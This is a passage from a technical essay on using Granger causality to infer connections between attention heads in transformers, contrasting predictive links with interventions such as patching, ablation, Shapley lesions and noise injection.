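Even when the test correctly finds a connection, the size of the Granger causality value may not accurately reflect the connection's strength. Zhou and colleagues found that the value was proportional to the square of the coupling strength. In the earlier two-unit example, reducing the weight from 0.4 to 0.04 makes the value about 86 times smaller, close to the 100-fold drop expected from a square relationship. Weak connections are therefore much harder to detect than one would expect from their weights.

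The relationship between a connection's strength and the size of its link also depends on what else differs between the units. Across their 84 simulations of the crab circuit, Kispersky and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between the two, with $R^2$ between 0 and 0.05 for each of the five connections. Those simulations varied the properties of the receiving neurons as well as the connections. A neuron that is easy to excite may respond strongly to a weak input, and the link's size reflects both the neuron's excitability and the connection's strength.

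In Pelle and colleagues' simulations, the signal's rhythm also affected the measured link. When they increased the strength of the connection from a gamma region to a theta region from 20 to 120, the measured link rose from 0.2 to 2.0, or from about 0.15 to 1 in a second software package. The same increase in the connection from theta to gamma had only a small effect. Above a strength of 60, it also made the link from gamma to theta look stronger, although that connection had not changed. They concluded that absolute sizes are uninformative and that researchers should compare only changes measured under identical conditions.

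The same caution applies to attention heads. A head that responds to every comma and a head that follows the topic of a document vary at very different rates, so the sizes of their links are not directly comparable.

#### Excitation and inhibition

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether Granger causality can detect inhibitory connections, which reduce the target's activity. Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008), in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, claimed that it cannot, but the later studies show that it can. Kispersky and colleagues found links between inhibitory model neurons and got equivalent results when they made the connections excitatory. Pelle and colleagues found that the test was more sensitive to inhibition and overestimated the relative strength of inhibitory connections in networks with both kinds.

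The formula for the two-unit example supports the later studies. The weight appears only as $a^2$, so weights of 0.4 and −0.4 give links of the same size, because a negative weight is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same magnitude.

Cadotte and colleagues' claim is correct in one special case, when the target is already silent. Inhibition then has nothing to reduce, so the test will find no link. The same can happen in an artificial network, because many artificial units output zero whenever their total input is negative. To detect a connection that lowers such a unit's input, the researcher needs to run the network on inputs for which the unit would be active without that connection.

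### How a transformer compares

In all the successful tests, the units' activity varied, noise entered the network while it ran, and the researchers recorded every relevant unit often enough to see a source change before its target. A feedforward transformer, whose heads pass information only from lower layers to higher ones, meets some of these conditions much better than others.

**Varied activity** is the easiest condition to meet, because a researcher can choose the text. Results from the decision network suggest choosing text that is demanding for the relevant heads. A study of heads that match pronouns to names, for example, should include sentences with several possible names. It should avoid long stretches of repetitive text, such as tables or lists in a fixed format, which could create the same problem as the crab's rhythm. If every row of a table has the same sequence of tokens,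 a head that responds to the second column will help predict one that responds to the fourth. Some heads may also give nearly the same output on almost any text, and a null result for them would be as uninformative as one for a saturated region.

Noise is the condition that an ordinary transformer does not meet. Supplied text determines every activation. Sampling adds some randomness when the model generates its own text, but each sampled token reaches all the heads together. The heads therefore have no equivalent of the variations that begin in one neuron and travel to another.

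Adding independent noise to each head's output, or leaving on dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero, would make the transformer more like the simulations in which the test worked. But it would also change the behaviour the researcher wants to study. A researcher who has added known noise to a source also no longer needs a Granger test, because they can directly measure how much of that noise reaches the target.

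Researchers can record a transformer completely, and far more easily than a brain, but they can control for only part of the record. Pelle and colleagues could control for all seven regions because each region also received its own noise, which left something for the source to predict. Controlling for a transformer's whole residual stream leaves the source nothing to predict.

Time resolution depends on which axis is treated as time. In Pelle and colleagues' simulations, a signal took exactly one sample, or 10 ms, to travel between regions. Along the token axis, much of the influence between heads has a lag of zero. Recording more often would not help, because each head has only one output per token, but including a lag-zero term partly compensates. Along the depth axis, the problem is instead that an ordinary head has no history.

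Transformers also have no sparse wiring diagram for the test to recover. Every head can in principle affect every head in a higher layer, whereas most pairs in the network of 100 neurons had no connection. It is therefore more useful to ask how strongly one head affects another on a given kind of text.

A researcher can still do a partial check by extending the reverse-direction test to every influence that the architecture rules out. With supplied text, GPT-2 small has 11,088 directed pairs of attention heads with no influence from the first head to the second: 1,584 within layers and 9,504 from a higher layer to a lower one. The researcher could run the complete procedure on these pairs along the token axis, with the same controls and corrections but no lag-zero term for the source, and count the links it reports, all of which would be false. The proportion of pairs with a reported link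 would show how often the procedure reports influence where there is only shared information, although the rate could differ for pairs that run from a lower layer to a higher one.

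## Deciding what a result says about mechanism

A Granger-causal link from component A to component B supports the claim that A's past improves the prediction of B. Most people who look for such links want to know whether setting A to another value would change B. Either claim can be true without the other, so establishing the first doesn't establish the second, even with more data or a better regression.

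With $x$ as the source, $y$ as the target, and $x^-$ and $y^-$ as their pasts, the claim about prediction is

$$p(y_t \mid y^-, x^-) \neq p(y_t \mid y^-).$$

The claim about intervention is that some pair of values, $v$ and $w$, would lead to different results:

$$p(y_t \mid do(x_{t-1}=v)) \neq p(y_t \mid do(x_{t-1}=w)).$$

Judea Pearl's notation $do(x=v)$ means that a researcher forces $x$ to the value $v$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. This breaks the connection between $x$ and whatever normally determines its value. If two heads respond to quotation marks, a large output from one is a reason to expect a large output from the other, unless a researcher forced the first output.

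### What interpretability researchers mean by a mechanism

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) follows research on causality in defining a mechanism as a chain of causes and effects that leads from one event to another. The paper notes that interpretability researchers often use the word more loosely, for any reverse-engineered account of how a network works.

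Under the stricter definition, head A is part of the mechanism behind head B's output if changing A would change B. Mueller and colleagues measure such changes as an indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(u \mid z = z_1) - m(u \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

Here $u$ is the input, $z_1$ is the component's natural activation on that input, $z_2$ is the replacement value, and $m$ is whatever the researcher measures. When the replacement is the component's value on another input, researchers call the intervention patching. Most studies measure the network's final output, but to test whether A affects B, the researcher can change A's activation and measure B's.

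*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks using Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

The running example is a model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, since an earlier layer may influence both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

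A Granger test measures association. It is more selective than a plain correlation because it accounts for time order and the target's own history, but the data still come from observing the network without intervening on it.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a question about two heads on one prompt, because an ordinary transformer is deterministic and the researcher can change A and rerun the same prompt. Their view is fairer for questions about human concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change to make a model less honest without changing anything else about it.

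### Three cases in which the claims separate

These cases follow from algebra and from how a transformer computes. No published study appears to have measured any of them between components of a trained transformer.

#### A guess at the next word

A language model learns to predict the next token, so its late layers at one token should contain a prediction of the next. Its early layers at the next token respond to the token that actually appears. When the text is supplied rather than generated by the model, late activations should therefore help predict early activations one token later, even though no path leads from the late layer to the early one.

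Suppose an early head outputs 1 at every comma and 0 elsewhere, and 5% of tokens are commas. A component in the last layer outputs the model's probability that the next token is a comma, which is 0.5 at a tenth of positions and 0 at the rest. If these probabilities are accurate and the early head's past outputs don't help predict its next one, the variance of the prediction error is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ without the late component and $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$ with it. The link from the late component to the early head then has size 0.64, more than three times that of the real connection in the two-unit example.

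Patching the late component would not change the early head, because the next token comes from the text, whatever the model predicts. Controlling for the preceding words would remove the link in principle, but a linear regression on their embeddings is unlikely to reproduce a prediction that the model needed many layers to compute.

The same problem can arise in the direction the architecture allows. A head in layer 3 may contain a rough guess at the next word, and a head in layer 8 may respond to that word when it arrives. The link from layer 3 to layer 8 could come entirely from the guess, even though a path exists between the two heads.

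#### A constant signal

Now suppose a source head always outputs 1, and the target follows

$$y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 2\,x_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is noise with an average of zero. The target's average $\mu$ satisfies $\mu = 0.6\mu + 2$, so it is 5. If the researcher zeroes the source, the average falls to 3 at the next step, then to 1.8 and 1.08, and eventually to 0.

The Granger test detects no dependence, because the source never varies and the restricted model's constant already accounts for its contribution of 2. A source that varies slightly is almost as hard to detect. If its output is 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $u_t$ has variance 1, adding the source's past to the model reduces the error variance by only 0.04%.

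Replacing the source's output with its average also has no effect, because the average is 1. Patching in a value from another text has no effect either. Zeroing measures the effect of removing the head's whole contribution, whereas the other replacements measure only the effect of its variation. A researcher who reports that a head "has no effect" therefore needs to state what value replaced its output.

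#### A source that varies more

In the two-unit model, when the source's noise has variance 1, the link has a size of 0.185 with one lag in each regression. Raising that variance to 4 increases the size to 0.566, and the share of error variance that the source's past removes rises from 17% to 43%. The weight from source to target is 0.4 in both cases, so forcing the source up by one unit still raises the target by 0.4 at the next step.

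Patching doesn't fully avoid this problem if the replacement values come from other inputs. A source with four times the variance has values that are typically twice as far apart, so a typical patch has twice the effect on the target. To compare connections, the researcher can divide the change in the target by the change in the source, which gives 0.4 in both cases.

The paper *When Two Become One* recommends using transfer entropy only to test whether a causal interaction exists, and a different measure to quantify its effect. It warns that even the test for existence has strong limitations.

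### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about whether these gaps are faults in the measure. In 2011, Hu and colleagues objected that Granger values do not consistently follow the coefficients of the system that generated the data, and proposed a measure based on the coefficients instead. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, replied that the test was never meant to recover coefficients. They pointed out that multiplying a series by a constant changes the coefficients but not the Granger value, so one number cannot measure both.

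By "effect", Barrett and Barnett mean the reduction in prediction error when the model includes the source. An interpretability researcher usually means the change that an intervention would cause. The two meanings separate in an example that Barrett and Barnett defend, where the past of one series fully determines another. A simple system of this kind is

$$x_t = y_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t.$$

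Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-2} + u_t$. With two lags of $y$ in both regressions, $x$ adds nothing and the size is zero. Barrett and Barnett consider zero correct in such cases because the source has no independent influence. That is right about prediction, but all of $y$'s dependence on its own past passes through $x$, and forcing $x$ up by one unit would raise $y$ by 0.5.

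Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, reopened the argument with two criticisms, one of which was the bias and variance of separately fitted models. Stokes had described a single-model solution in his 2015 thesis, so the two sides did not disagree about how to fix this problem.

The other criticism was that Granger causality depends on the "transmitter" and the "channel" but not on the "receiver". In the two-unit example, the transmitter is the source with its own memory, the channel is the weight of 0.4, and the receiver is the target's weight on its own past. The link's size is 0.184 whether that last weight is 0.6 or 0.9. But an intervention has very different results. If the researcher keeps the source one unit higher than usual, the target's average eventually rises by

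$$\frac{a}{1-b},$$

where $a$ is the weight from the source and $b$ is the target's weight on its own past. The rise is 1 when $b$ is 0.6 and 4 when $b$ is 0.9. Stokes and Purdon argued that neuroscientists want to explain the effects they observe, and that a measure which ignores the receiver cannot do this.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, replied that this independence was a known property, not a defect. They explained that Granger causality measures functional connectivity, which describes statistical dependence between recorded signals, rather than effective connectivity, which describes the physical mechanism that produced them. For studying the mechanism, they pointed to dynamic causal modelling, which compares a limited set of proposed circuits to find the one that best explains the data. This method needs well-supported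 hypotheses from the start, so it is poorly suited to exploration.

Stokes and Purdon (*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, 2017) asked how anyone could interpret the "information flow" that the test is supposed to measure. They argued that it makes sense only alongside the fitted model and its dynamics. Barnett and colleagues replied that information flow means a reduction in uncertainty. They said the autoregression, like the linear regression behind an ordinary correlation, is a way to calculate a statistical quantity and does not represent a circuit.

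Both sides are right about different claims. Barnett and colleagues successfully defend Granger causality as a measure of prediction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the source changed. *Granger causality revisited* (Friston, Bastos and colleagues, 2014) shows how to calculate the expected Granger values from the parameters of a model of neurons. A researcher cannot generally recover the parameters from those values, because different mechanisms can produce the same value, as the two receivers do.

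The name "Granger causality" is part of the trouble. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, defended the method against Stokes and Purdon's criticism but agreed that the word "causality" had contributed to problems of interpretation. An anaesthesia study, *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram*, suggested that "Granger precedence" might be more accurate, since the definition does not require physical manipulation.

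*Causality, mediation and time*, however, describes Granger causality as closely related to a mechanistic view, and argues that a detailed model of a process over time lets a researcher compute the effects of an input. This works in the two-unit example, where the full regression recovers both true weights and would correctly predict the result of a patch, but in the next-word example the regression would predict a large change from a patch that does nothing.

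### Which points carry over to artificial networks

The criticism about receivers applies to recurrent networks, where a unit's past can affect its present. It applies differently along the token axis of a standard transformer, because a head's output at one token cannot feed into the same head at the next. Suppose the full model for two heads predicts the target with a weight of 0.6 on the target's previous value and 0.4 on the source's. If these weights described a mechanism, raising the source by one unit at a single token would raise the target by 0.4 at the next token, 0.24 at the one after and 0.144 after that. The increases of 0.24 and 0.144 cannot arise through the target's own past. The weight of 0.6 comes from slow changes in the text, which patching the source does not alter.

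The distinction between functional and effective connectivity also applies to artificial networks, but researchers have much less reason to stop at functional connectivity, which is a predictive result. A neuroscientist may be able to set the activity of only a few neurons to a chosen value, or of none. With an artificial network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know the causal model exactly, can read every variable, and can intervene as often as they like.

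Barnett and colleagues' point about exploration survives best. The test can suggest connections when the researcher has no hypothesis about the circuit.

### Why run the test if intervention is possible

The usual argument for the test is that a single recording covers every pair of components, while each intervention requires another run. For attention heads in a small model, this advantage is modest, because a researcher can patch one head and record every head above it in the same run. GPT-2 small has 132 heads below its top layer, so 132 patched runs per input cover all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

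Analyzing recordings avoids more interventions as the number of possible sources grows. A sparse autoencoder can have more than 16,000 features at each layer, and a researcher may want to test each one at many positions in thousands of texts. Testing pairs or groups of features together multiplies the number of interventions. A recording can also be the only option, for example when a researcher has saved activations but no longer has access to the model.

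The other argument for the test is that it leaves the activations natural. It measures dependence while the network runs normally, including on rare inputs that a researcher might not think to patch. Seth wanted to keep his evolved controllers intact for a similar reason. This is an advantage, but it does not show that the measured dependence is causal.

### Where interventions mislead

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a head outputs 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones. If the two are equally common, its average output is 0, a value the head never produces. Replacing the head's output with this average may make later heads respond in ways they otherwise never would. Replacing it with the head's output on another text gives a value the head does produce, but the combination can still be unnatural, because the rest of the residual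 stream may indicate a singular noun while the patched head indicates a plural one.

#### Compensation by other components

McGrath and colleagues measured how disabling a layer affects later layers. They ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. For every prompt, they replaced the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, one at a time, with its output on other prompts.

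One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the score of the model's top-ranked token. The total effect is the change in that score after the layer is ablated, including the effects of any resulting changes in later layers. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation could also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

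Later layers compensated for the ablation. In some cases another attention layer contributed more than usual, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost score. A small change in the output after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant.

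If head B compensates when head A is ablated, the output may hardly change, so measuring B's activation can reveal a dependence that measuring the output would miss. However, B may respond to A only when A is damaged. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, a backup component outputs zero while the main component works correctly and takes over when it doesn't. A Granger test on the intact network finds no link because the backup's output never varies, but ablating the main component changes that output. The ablation reveals a real dependence that plays no role in the network's ordinary behaviour.

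#### One lesion at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested whether removing components one by one reliably shows what each one contributes. They evolved a small recurrent network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. They then removed each neuron and each connection separately.

Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did little harm, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that neuron 0 hardly mattered.

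Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed elements in combination and calculated each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For $N$ elements,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of elements that come before $i$ in a given order and $v(S)$ is the network's score when only those elements work. The formula averages how much element $i$ adds over every order. They approximated it with 1,000 random orders, and neuron 0 came out as the most influential neuron.

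This helps, for example, when two heads are duplicates. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one head works and 0 if neither does. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so single lesions make both look useless. In the Shapley calculation, whichever head is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each head 0.5.

Besides being computationally demanding, the method includes many combinations that remove most of the network, which takes it even further from its natural state than a single lesion does. For a transformer, it is probably better to restrict the combinations to a few heads that appear to carry the same signal.

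### Following up a link

The Granger test seems better suited to choosing candidates, and interventions to checking them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, follows a similar order, covering methods that locate important components and then methods that manipulate them.

The researcher should select links by their size on held-out text, since p-values mostly reflect the amount of data. They should also compare each link with a matched pair of components that has no link. For a link from head 2 of layer 4 to head 7 of layer 7, a good matched pair has the same target and another head in layer 4 that varies about as much as head 2. Changing almost any head in a transformer can change almost any later head a little, so changing the source of a link should move its target more than it does in matched pairs.

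On new documents, the researcher replaces the source's activation at position $s$ with its value from another text and records the target at the same position and several later ones. The average effect $k$ tokens later, measured in the target's own standard deviations, is

$$E_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\left|\tilde y^{(i)}_{s+k} - y^{(i)}_{s+k}\right|}{\mathrm{SD}(y)},$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the target's activation in the normal run on text $i$, $\tilde y^{(i)}$ is its activation in the patched run, and $N$ is the number of texts. The text must be the same in both runs, with no free generation, or a changed token could carry the effect to every head at once.

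The original regression allows a stricter check because its coefficient for each lag predicts the direction and size of the target's change. If the coefficient is 0.4 and the patch raises the source by 2, the target should rise by about 0.8. A researcher can compare the predicted and actual changes across many texts. If the target changes in ways unrelated to the predictions, the source does influence it, but the link found in the regression probably came from something else.

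Suppose the researcher tests 50 links, and in 36 of them the patch has a larger effect than in the matched pair. If the 50 comparisons were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. But many comparisons will share a head, so the researcher should group the results by source or target instead of treating each pair as independent evidence.

The intervention should also match the controls in the Granger test. If the test did not include relays, the researcher should let the effect of the patch spread through every intermediate component. This gives the total effect. If the test controlled for a relay, the researcher can patch the source while holding that relay at its normal value. For a single relay $M$, the comparison is

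$$Y(u \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u),$$

where $Y$ is the target, $Z$ is the source, $z'$ is its new value and $m(u)$ is the relay's activation in the normal run on input $u$. Holding every other component at its normal value gives the direct effect as McGrath and colleagues define it.

A null result needs its own follow-up, and the researcher can patch a random sample of unlinked pairs to estimate how many influences the Granger test missed. For these pairs, the researcher can also try patching in zero as well as a natural value, because if a source's output is constant, only zero would reveal its influence. If several heads carry similar signals, the researcher should also patch them together.

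#### An example with learned features

No published study appears to have carried out this whole procedure between attention heads. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed the same general plan in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, but used correlation instead of a Granger test. They ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts about facts, translations and verbs, and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer.

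At each layer, the researchers kept the features that were among the five most active at any token. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and discarded features that were often active in unrelated text. The remaining connections formed separate groups, such as one for China and one for capital cities.

They then set each group's features to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For most prompts, only a few groups had a large effect. They also tried to replace one answer with another, for example by suppressing the China group and strengthening the Nigeria group in a question about China's capital. On average, changing the concept this way worked 96% of the time for country facts, 75% for translations and 48% for verbs.

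The correlations compared features at the same token and took the direction of each connection from the order of the layers. They were not Granger tests, because they used no lagged values and did not control for each feature's own history. A same-token correlation can be very weak evidence of influence. If two features are active only at the word "China", their correlation across the prompt is 1 whether or not the lower feature affects the higher one.

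The causal evidence comes from the ablations, which tested whole groups and not the connections inside them. Testing a connection would require ablating the lower feature and measuring the higher one. The success rates also come from selected groups. For country facts, the researchers first ablated groups and kept those that changed the answers most meaningfully, so the 96% success rate does not estimate how often a group found by correlation has a causal role. Most of the groups found by correlation had little effect on the output, which shows why observational results need a follow-up test.

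#### Intervening from the start

In *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing*, He and Toyoizumi (2023) added random noise to a lower layer of a language model and measured how a higher layer responded at the same token and later ones, without an observational stage first. Their main analysis used layers 4 and 9 of the 12-layer OPT-125m, with each layer reduced to 20 principal components.

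For one source and one target, their measure at a delay of $\tau$ tokens is

$$C_\tau = \frac{1}{T-\tau}\sum_t dy_t\, dx_{t-\tau},$$

where $dx$ is the noise added to the source, $dy$ is the resulting change in the target, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the added noise is independent from token to token and from one source to another, with variance $s^2$, and the target responds roughly in proportion to it, $C_\tau / s^2$ estimates the target's response per unit of change in the source.

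A common driver cannot create this association, because the researcher generates the noise independently of the text. The measure is also correct in all three earlier cases. It is 0 for the late layer that predicts the next word, 2 for the head that always outputs 1, and 0.4 for the two-unit model, regardless of the variance of the source's own noise.

Adding noise also weakens the argument about compute. The effects of independent noise in different sources can be told apart, so one noisy run tests every component in a layer at once. Mapping the heads of GPT-2 small would take one clean run over the text and 11 noisy ones, although the researcher would need enough text to average out chance associations. The main limitation is that small amounts of noise measure only the response to small changes. Larger changes may push a component past a threshold or trigger compensation.

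He and Toyoizumi's way of counting links is less useful for finding connections. They summed the absolute values over all delays and counted a pair as linked if its total was above the median, so half of all pairs will pass in any network, even one with no connections. A better threshold would come from repeating the calculation with noise that the researcher generated but never added to the network.

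The median was adequate for the study's purpose, which was to rank the higher layer's components by how many sources influenced them. The study then compared this ranking with brain recordings of people listening to stories. Components with many incoming links were relatively better at predicting brain regions whose activity changed slowly, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 44 regions. The correlation was 0.47 with GPT-2, but only 0.23 and not statistically significant with the larger OPT-350m. These correlations are moderate evidence for a similarity between language models and the brain, but the comparison does not test how accurately the method identifies individual connections.

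### Reading the two results together

| Granger test | Intervention on the source | What the researcher can conclude | Possible explanations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Target changes more than in matched pairs | The source influences the target on this kind of input | The link may still come partly from shared information; compare the change with the regression's prediction |
| Link | No more change than in matched pairs | The source is a useful predictor, but there is no evidence of a particular influence | A common driver, a guess at the next word, a replacement too similar to the original, or two paths that cancel |
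| No link | Target changes more than in matched pairs | The source can influence the target, although its past does not improve the prediction | A constant source, duplicate signals, a nonlinear or same-token influence that the test left out, or a backup that acts only after damage |
| No link | No more change than in matched pairs | There is no evidence of a particular influence on these inputs with this replacement | A constant source replaced by its average, a component that these inputs leave inactive, or an influence that appears only when several sources change together |
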